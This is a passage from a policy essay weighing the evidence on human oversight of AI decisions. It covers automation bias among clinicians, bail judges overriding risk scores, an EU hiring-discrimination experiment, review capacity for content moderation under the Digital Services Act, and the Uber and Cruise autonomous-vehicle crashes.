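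The study concludes that vendors should set their systems to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. But readers took longer on cases with more prompts, spending 25 seconds on a case with none and 34 seconds on one with four or more. The paper calls this a pilot study. Its cases were chosen to include an unusually large number that the AI got wrong, and everyone read without AI first, so the order could explain some of the change. In a separate study from Milan, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

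Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. In an eye-tracking study described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI support made them more accurate at detecting breast cancer. They spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This shift of attention helps when the cancer is in a flagged area, but it probably also explains some of the misses when the cancer is elsewhere.

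### Where the 45.5% figure comes from

Discussions of the AI Act sometimes cite a much more alarming number. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance, and treats this as a failure of the Act's provision on automation bias. The number is accurate, but the original study shows oversight working better than Bauer suggests.

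*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order, which produced 8,000 readings with AI.

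With AI, the clinicians got 290 of those readings wrong. In 132 of them, the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. Wang and colleagues count these 132, or 45.5% of the errors, as automation bias. That is a large share, but of far fewer errors than the roughly 1,020 the clinicians had made without AI. The AI misled them in 1.7% of readings and corrected them in 10.4%, and their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%.

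Some of the 132 may not be automation bias, because people who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. The study attributes every such change towards the AI's wrong answer to the AI's influence.

The published breakdown also gives a detection rate. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings. Clinicians who saw its output still reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of those cases, compared with 77% when they read the same scans alone. They rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's correct diagnoses. Together, the clinicians and the AI were wrong 3.6% of the time, which is less than half the AI's error rate and also lower than the clinicians' rate alone. Bauer cites this study as evidence against human oversight, but its results show synergy between the clinicians and the AI.

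The results do cast doubt on the provision in Article 14 of the AI Act that providers should enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Wang and colleagues told the clinicians how accurate the system was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. Each diagnosis came with a confidence figure and a matching colour. The AI still misled clinicians most often where it displayed a confidence of 25%. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them. The study had no unwarned group, so the warnings may have prevented some errors, but they didn't prevent them all.

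The clinicians whose accuracy improved most with the AI were also misled by it most often. Fifteen orthopaedic doctors without specialist training in sports medicine improved from 79.0% to 95.5% accuracy, and the AI misled each of them on an average of 4.5 out of 200 scans. Nine specialists improved from 96.5% to 98.2%, and it misled each of them on an average of 1.6. A hospital that wants reviewers who catch the AI's mistakes would choose the specialists, but giving the software to the other doctors would improve accuracy far more.

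Wang and colleagues propose hiding the AI's diagnosis where it is more likely to mislead than to help. Hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have cut the misleading cases by 41.7% and the helpful corrections by only 3.2%. Total errors would have fallen by about 9%, from 290 to 265. They simulated this with the same data they had used to choose the scans, so the benefit could be smaller on new data. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to clinical predictions that are less accurate for certain groups of patients.

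### Explanations and checkable evidence

Explanations of an AI system's output are meant to help reviewers see where it went wrong. Sarah Jabbour, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested them as a way to limit the harm from biased AI, but that nobody had established whether they worked. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on hospital clinicians in 13 US states, using written cases. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) reports that ordinary AI models made the clinicians more accurate and systematically biased ones made them less accurate. Image-based explanations, a common kind, didn't undo the harm.

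This fits the meta-analysis, in which neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. It also fits a newer experiment by Xu and colleagues, who gave more than 420 people questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, long documents and deception detection. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the questions in the main test, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the participants.

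People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. That is fewer than three in ten of the AI's errors, so even with perfect attention, participants in this experiment would have left most of them uncorrected. The participants were members of the public, and experts would probably have recognised more errors.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the AI had the least confidence and showed people its two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. The help did little to make people better at catching the AI's mistakes, since they gained only 5.3 points on the questions it got wrong, which could easily be chance.

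Some explanations give the reviewer something to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a company sues somebody over a debt and that person doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company by default. Staff must first check that the company's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements, and have about four minutes per case.

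For each requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages in the file and picks out quotations and tables. A program then discards any that don't appear in the file. After that, a language model (GPT-4.1) writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the passages. If the assistant gives the date of the last payment as 4 December 2022, the reviewer can open the page and check whether that date is there.

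Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took 25.9% less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although those differences could be due to chance.

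The task probably explains much of the contrast with Xu and colleagues' experiment. Checking a date against a document is much quicker than finding it in 55 pages, and accuracy improved most on requirements that involve searching many pages for a specific fact. Checking an answer to a hard science question can take as much knowledge as answering it, and someone reviewing a prediction of a job applicant's performance has no document to check it against.

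The benefit for the most serious defects is less certain, because there were few of them. In 11 reviews, the case had a flaw that should have prevented any judgment. The students with the assistant rejected nine and those without it rejected eight. In 18 reviews, the company had asked for more than it was entitled to, and the difference was larger, 17 against 11.

People also miss a lot when no AI is involved. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment that the court's own staff had handled, and found that the court had granted all 92, though six should have failed outright. The students did better even without the assistant, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. With the usual four minutes, court staff might open fewer of the cited pages and accept more of the assistant's mistakes.

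## Whether reviewers override rightly, and whether that reduces discrimination

Reviewers who override an AI system are often wrong to do so. In a study of 62 bail judges in one American city, about nine in ten did worse when they departed from a risk score than they would have by following it. In a European experiment, professionals in hiring and lending followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The best contrary evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff were less likely to follow the software when its scores were wrong.

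### Twelve pairs of applicants

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the European experiment in 2023 to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and chose how much to repay. On average, the applicants solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

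The researchers then trained AI models on these results to predict who would make a productive employee or a generous borrower. A "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Finally, 1,411 people who worked in human resources (HR) or banking in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded every applicant on a five-step scale from a double minus to a double plus. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. HR staff earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

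The table shows how well the chosen applicants performed, and how well the AI's own choices would have performed.

| Average result | People alone | People with fair AI | People with generic AI | Fair AI's choices | Generic AI's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid (banking) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved (HR) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants did no better with AI than without it, and those who decided alone did no better than chance. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants followed it only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The fair AI had no more influence than the generic one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow it more.

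The results on discrimination are less straightforward. Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. The fair AI removed this slight preference, so the "gender bias" it reduced was a bias against men. In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues say the generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. In their longer report, they more cautiously attribute the reversal mainly to male participants and describe the AI's gender grades as only marginally influential.

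The evidence on nationality is firmer. The regression estimates imply that German participants without AI chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italian participants chose each about equally often. The generic AI made participants from both countries less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not change the German participants' bias, because they could still see nationality on the screen.

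*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), a summary of the study, suggests that human oversight "may even perpetuate" discrimination. Whether it does depends on what oversight is compared with. In the experiment, people with the generic AI discriminated more against Italians than people with no AI. But if the generic AI had chosen alone, its preferences would have decided nearly every close case. People followed its strongest advice 55% of the time, so they must have passed on only a fraction of its bias. They also lost most of its accuracy, so they diluted the AI's judgment rather than correcting it.

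### Why professionals went along with a biased AI

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and would follow a company policy that favoured certain applicants. One German participant asked whose perspective the AI should take, and answered: "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest why a reviewer might recognise discrimination and leave it in place.

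The payment scheme gave participants the same incentive. The generic AI's choices performed better than the fair AI's, so anyone who wanted to earn more should have followed the discriminatory advice. The advantage may be exaggerated, because Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. But the conflict is realistic, since an employer who judges recruiters on sales figures and also expects them to reject biased recommendations may be making incompatible demands.

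The results may not apply to real offices, for several reasons. Following the generic AI every time would have earned a banker only about 43 cents more and an HR manager about 84 cents more, so participants had little reason to study the grades. They saw no CVs and met no applicants. The "interview score" came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, and HR staff complained that income was irrelevant to hiring. The applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in choices made without AI, which suggests that many participants were close to guessing. A recruiter who has to work with the person she hires, and whose employer could face a discrimination claim, would probably take more care.

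On the other hand, participants in the experiment got a notice saying that the software favoured men, which made one part of the job unusually easy because recruiters rarely get such a notice. They still rated the two AIs as equally fair. How much they said they had relied on the AI also bore no relation to how often they had followed it. An employer may therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they think independently.

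### Following advice that suits prior belief

Selective adherence means following a system's advice when it agrees with what one already believes and discounting it when it doesn't. Automation bias lets through errors of every kind, while a selective reviewer lets through the errors that match her expectations and may overrule correct outputs that don't.

Suppose a fair hiring system rejects 20 of 100 local applicants and 20 of 100 equally qualified foreign ones. A recruiter who expects foreign applicants to be weaker lets all 20 of their rejections stand. The local rejections surprise her, so she checks them again and reverses 10. The company has then rejected 10 local applicants and 20 foreign ones. An inspector would probably think she was reviewing conscientiously, because she overrode a quarter of the rejections and every override helped an applicant.

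Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen that reported this pattern among public officials. Street-level officials in the study trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. The software can then make an existing prejudice look objective. An official who might have doubted her hunch about a claimant has less reason to doubt it once the software's recommendation matches it.

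Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants used the AI to support their own preferences, but their data give this mixed support. The generic AI, which preferred men, influenced male participants more than female ones. On nationality, though, Italians shifted more, and they shifted against their own compatriots. Participants who had stated a preference beforehand for a certain gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly, and this tendency was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. If people had been using the AI mainly to support their preferences, those preferences should have affected their choices more when they had it.

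The same result is also evidence against the worry that a fair AI might help a prejudiced manager discriminate more precisely, by giving her an unbiased grade that she could then adjust in favour of the people she prefers. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it, although participants remained biased when they used the fair AI.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Courts provide better evidence about real decisions because many American judges see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant, and can ignore both.

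Early research on these tools was discouraging. Green reviewed studies published between 2006 and 2021, including one by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson in 2018, and reported that judges in several jurisdictions often detained people despite recommendations to release them. Other work from the period found that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In such a court, introducing a score can widen the racial gap even if the score treats both groups alike, because judges follow more of the lenient recommendations for white defendants.

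*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how judges used a risk assessment tool in sentencing, where they may consider more than the risk of reoffending. Judges changed their sentences in response to the tool's scores but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways, and the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly reduced imprisonment overall but led to longer sentences for young people.

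In an earlier version of that work, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimated that full compliance might also have slightly increased racial disparities, so judicial discretion does not always make discrimination worse. The result for young defendants also shows why it is hard to call an override wrong. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a risk tool gives them higher risk scores, but a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy. An override that looks like a mistaken prediction may therefore be a deliberate decision to punish less.

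*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids most of this difficulty by studying a court where the law gives judges a narrower task. Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city are supposed to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low, and they may not use bail to punish. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

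These judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because the tool recommended release far more often, the two kinds of override were roughly equal in number. The older view that judges override mostly to detain people does not hold for this court.

To tell whether the overrides were right, the researchers had to solve two problems. One is that judges differ in leniency. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she predicts it perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

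misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

A positive number means that she chose worse than the algorithm.

The other problem is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those people is close to what it would be if all defendants below that score were released. Where no judge was lenient enough, they extrapolated from the pattern across judges. They got similar results with several ways of extrapolating, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests as misconduct.

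On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 has the same main result.

### What the better judges did differently

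The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, although the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their success seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm ignored.

Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that contained the score and details such as the exact charges, whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns court staff had noted. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records also show that the less successful judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state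 address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain the next low-risk defendants, who were unrelated to that case. This did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people they released.

A court would struggle to let only its best judges override the score, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which ones are best, even after more than three years of data. A company with ten reviewers and a few months of records would find it harder still. Counting overrides would not help, since good and bad judges made them at similar rates.

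The problem may extend beyond courts. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode a job test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, judges made fewer errors than the tool would have made alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of the 943 hearings where they did not see it, and in 24.5% of the 948 where they did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but not the overall error rate. When judges and the tool disagreed, the judges were usually more lenient. Replacing the judges with a large language model would also have produced worse decisions, although that comparison dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

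The two studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, so they tested only whether it ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood, including a threshold that led it to recommend cash bail too often. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still have a badly set threshold. In that case, the judges' overrides would help mainly by correcting for the threshold, which the court could also change directly.

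Judges may also have reasons to override that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the tool can point to its recommendation, while one who overrode it must defend the decision alone. A reviewer worried about blame may follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong, or detain someone she thinks is safe to release.

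The most recent overview, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also identifies large gaps in research on how judges respond to such advice and why their responses differ. Modest effects weaken the case for these tools as much as the case for oversight, because if judges mostly decide as they would have anyway, the tools can do little good or harm.

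### Face matches in London and phone calls in Allegheny County

Unlike judges who overrule good advice, police officers in London trusted software too readily when they tried out live facial recognition, which alerted them to possible matches among passers-by. Green cites a 2020 account by Fussey and Murray, who found that officers judged the matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

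If 20 of every 100 alerts are right, officers who accept 60 must be accepting at least 40 false ones, even if they recognise every true match. Each false match they accept gives them a reason to stop an innocent person in the street. In 2020, reporters described the first known American arrest caused by a faulty face match. Detroit police had arrested a man solely because of a clearly incorrect match.

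Recognition software has improved since then, and people can do better than the London officers did. Untrained volunteers in a study by Edakoth and colleagues rejected most false matches. But they were judging photographs, with no suspect who might get away and no reason to want the match to be real.

The strongest case for reviewers comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline see a tool's risk score for each report when they help decide whether to send an investigator. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, acknowledges a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

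For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of the scores it showed. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used this fault to study whether workers were more likely to override a score that was wrong. Workers had not simply ignored the tool, since their decisions moved closer to its assessments overall after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score misstated the risk. The argument for human oversight depends on reviewers doing this, and neither the bail judges nor the participants in the European experiment did it consistently.

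The most likely explanation is that the workers had the caller's report, which was unaffected by the fault that corrupted the score. The tool calculated that score from recorded data. If a teacher describes a child with repeated unexplained bruises and the screen shows a very low risk, the worker has a reason to distrust the score.

A London officer comparing two faces had no extra information at first, so he and the software could both mistake a stranger for a wanted man who looked similar. He could get more by asking the person for identification, but only after stopping them. Participants in the European experiment had only the six facts that the generic AI had used. Most of the bail judges did have extra information but used it badly, so having it is not enough.

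The Allegheny result shows only how staff responded to faulty scores, and a worker can rightly distrust a score and still make a poor decision about the family. A miscalculated score may also be easier to catch than a biased one. If a tool rated every poor family slightly too high, the score would not seem wrong on any single call.

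## Where speed, volume and autonomy defeat case-by-case review

Nobody can approve every decision of every AI system, so the fourth premise of the argument for a uniform requirement fails if "checking" means putting a human in the loop. Software removes more than half a million posts a day from TikTok in the EU alone, and a driverless car may have about a second to brake for a pedestrian. People can still decide complaints, set limits in advance and approve a few irreversible acts. These tasks are feasible in many more uses than approving every decision, although the evidence on how well people perform them is mixed.

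### Four properties of a use

Staff on the Allegheny County hotline could listen to a caller, look at the risk score and think before deciding whether to send an investigator. Whether a reviewer elsewhere can do anything similar depends on four properties of the use:

- The time to act runs from when the reviewer sees an output to the last moment at which she can change the result.
- The number of decisions determines how many reviewers the deployer needs, or how little time each decision gets.
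- The reviewer's independent knowledge is whatever she knows that the system did not use.
- Reversibility is how far somebody can undo the act later, and how much harm remains afterwards.

A deployer can delay decisions to give reviewers more time, and can hire more reviewers. Giving them independent knowledge is harder, because an extra hour with a file doesn't help much if the file contains only what the software has already used. The check can wait until after an action if the action is reversible, but otherwise it has to come first.

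The table applies the four properties to the housing example and to the uses discussed below.

| Decision | Time to act | Number of decisions | Independent knowledge | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a housing claim | Days | Hundreds a day | The claimant's own account, if anyone asks for it | Mostly, though the rent may be late |
| Removing a post from a large social network | Minutes or hours, if the post is spreading | Hundreds of thousands a day | Little, until the user explains the post | Mostly, though the post may have lost its audience |
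| Deciding a complaint about a removal | Days | Tens of thousands a day | The user's explanation | Mostly |
| Braking for a pedestrian | Seconds or less | Continuous | Everything visible through the windscreen | No |
| Sending an order to a stock exchange | Far less than a second | Thousands a minute | Little about any single order | Rarely |
| A routine step by a software agent | As long as the user likes, if the agent waits | Perhaps hundreds per task | What the user wanted | Usually |
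| A payment or deletion by a software agent | As long as the user likes, if the agent waits | A few per task | What the user wanted | Often not |

Social networks and software agents each appear twice because the same product can make some decisions that a person could sensibly review and some that a person couldn't. A legal category based on industry, such as all AI in transport or all AI in employment, will therefore include both kinds of decision.

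### Volume: half a million removals a day

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends five minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 833 hours a day. The deployer would need about 119 reviewers, each working seven hours without a break. If the system runs every day and the reviewers work five days a week, the deployer would need about 167, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

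A bank that makes 10,000 mortgage decisions a day could afford five minutes of human review for each, since a loan is worth far more than the reviewer's time, but a newspaper that filters 10,000 reader comments could not. Reviewing a large number of decisions is rarely physically impossible, but it costs money, and the deployer can lower that cost only by hiring cheaper reviewers or giving them less time.

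Content moderation on a large social network can leave very little time for a person to review each decision. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review. That is about 540,000 automated removals a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take some 6,400 people on duty every day, but TikTok reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

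TikTok could have a person approve every removal with about 640 reviewers if each decision took 30 seconds. But that is roughly the time it takes to watch a short video once.

The figure also depends on what counts as a decision. Leaving a post up after software examines it is also a decision, and it may be a harmful one. TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. This implies some 380 million uploads a day. TikTok would need about 450,000 reviewers on duty every day to give each upload 30 seconds. A rule that covered only removals would require far fewer reviewers, but they would never see the threats and frauds the software missed.

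#### People at the complaint stage

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, lets platforms automate the initial decision to remove content. If a user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

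This arrangement improves two of the four properties. There are far fewer complaints than removals, and the user can supply information the software lacked, for instance that a violent clip came from a news report. The drawback is that the removal takes effect before the review. A shop, for example, gains very little from getting its advertisement back after the sale has ended. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) questions whether a later review can repair harm that an automated removal has already done.

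Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions when users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the platforms' official reports, puts the share at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46.2%, Snapchat 11.8%, YouTube 9.6% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%.

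Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate", but it covers only decisions that users contested, and people contest the ones they think are wrong. The error rate over all decisions must be much lower. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large networks and found that TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation in the same half-year. Precision is the share of the posts the software acted on that broke the rules, so about 2.4% of its actions were mistakes by TikTok's own measure.

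TikTok reports taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules. If 2.4% of them were wrong, TikTok made about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet judging by the complaint figures, it reversed about 7.1 million decisions. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since some complaints concern decisions by human moderators or posts that TikTok had declined to remove, and Maynard counts partial reversals. But many users whose posts are wrongly removed never complain, so the true number of mistakes is probably higher than 6.2 million.

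YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times in six months for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which supports Huq's point that people who were rightly refused will also appeal. Very few users go on to the independent settlement bodies that the DSA provides for. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided. Of the 7,770 that those bodies decided, 85.5% went against the platform. The European Commission gives a lower figure, 52% of closed cases, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Even the lower figure suggests that the platforms' internal reviews leave many mistakes uncorrected, although users who persist this far probably have stronger cases than most.

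#### Does a person have to read each complaint?

The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't require a human to review every complaint. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), they point out that recital 58 of the Act makes complaint-handling "systems" subject to human review, without mentioning individual complaints. On this reading, staff could supervise the system and study representative samples of its decisions. Griffin and Stallman would still let most people who lose a whole account appeal to a human.

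They consider it neither practical nor desirable for people to review every contested decision. The claim that it is impractical looks too strong. TikTok decided about 84,000 complaints a day in the second half of 2025. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would occupy about 1,000 people a day, a large part of its EU moderation staff but well within the size of workforce it has employed.

Their doubts about quality are more convincing. Moderators work to strict quotas, often for low pay, and if given more cases they may just approve more of the software's decisions. A small, well-trained team that finds out why the software confuses war reporting with terrorist propaganda could prevent thousands of wrong removals at once. But under this reading of Article 20, someone could have a post removed and a complaint rejected without any person reviewing the case.

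Regulators would also struggle to tell which decisions involved a person. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' summary reports with the records of individual decisions that the DSA requires them to submit to a database, and the two often disagreed. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of the individual decisions as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it often acted almost instantly. If a law required human approval for each removal, inspectors would depend on records like these to enforce it.

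### Speed: Tempe, driverless taxis and trading

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

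- The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at various moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her previous movements whenever the classification changed, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back any braking for one second in such situations, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason.
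- At 0.2 seconds, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator took hold of the steering wheel.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about five seconds and looked up about a second before the impact.

No driver can react to an alarm in a fifth of a second, so an operator who relied on the alarm could not have prevented the crash. But the NTSB concluded that an operator who was watching the road would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. Human oversight failed in Tempe because the alarm came late and the operator had stopped watching, as people commonly do when they almost never have to intervene.

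Uber's management made this more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, the company put two people in each test car. It then cut this to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision among the contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company.

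An automatic safeguard might have worked better. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo simulated the crash for the investigators with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

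#### Keeping an operator aboard

Driverless taxis seem to crash much less than human drivers do. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver through January of that year. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

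The company produced these figures itself, though from crash reports it must file with the federal government. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths, since American drivers cause little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

Waymo compares AI alone with a human alone, so its data do not show whether AI with an operator aboard, as a rule might require, is safer than AI alone. They do suggest that the operator would have to stay alert for months to intervene usefully once, and she might cause a crash by grabbing the wheel unnecessarily.

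In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require a trained person in every autonomous truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, supported the bills. Supporters argued that a loaded truck can do far more damage than a car and that the technology was unproven on motorways. They also wanted to protect drivers' jobs. Newsom said state regulators already had the power to set safety rules for these vehicles.

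The concern about jobs is legitimate, but it is separate from whether an operator prevents crashes. The argument that the technology is unproven is strongest during testing, when errors are frequent and engineers need to learn about them. It weakens as the error rate falls, but a permanent mandate would apply regardless.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 better supports having a person present. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash, and the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

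No operator could have done much about the first impact. But anyone in the driving seat would have seen the woman disappear under the bonnet and kept the car still. There was enough time after the crash for a person to think before pulling over, and they would have known that she was under the car, which the software had not detected. A remote operator with a good camera view might also have kept the car still, if it had to wait for permission before moving again.

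#### Limits on automated trading

Even an alert person watching the right screen is too slow to review orders on a stock exchange one by one. Trading software can send an order in a small fraction of a second, and a faulty program can send thousands before anyone has read the first.

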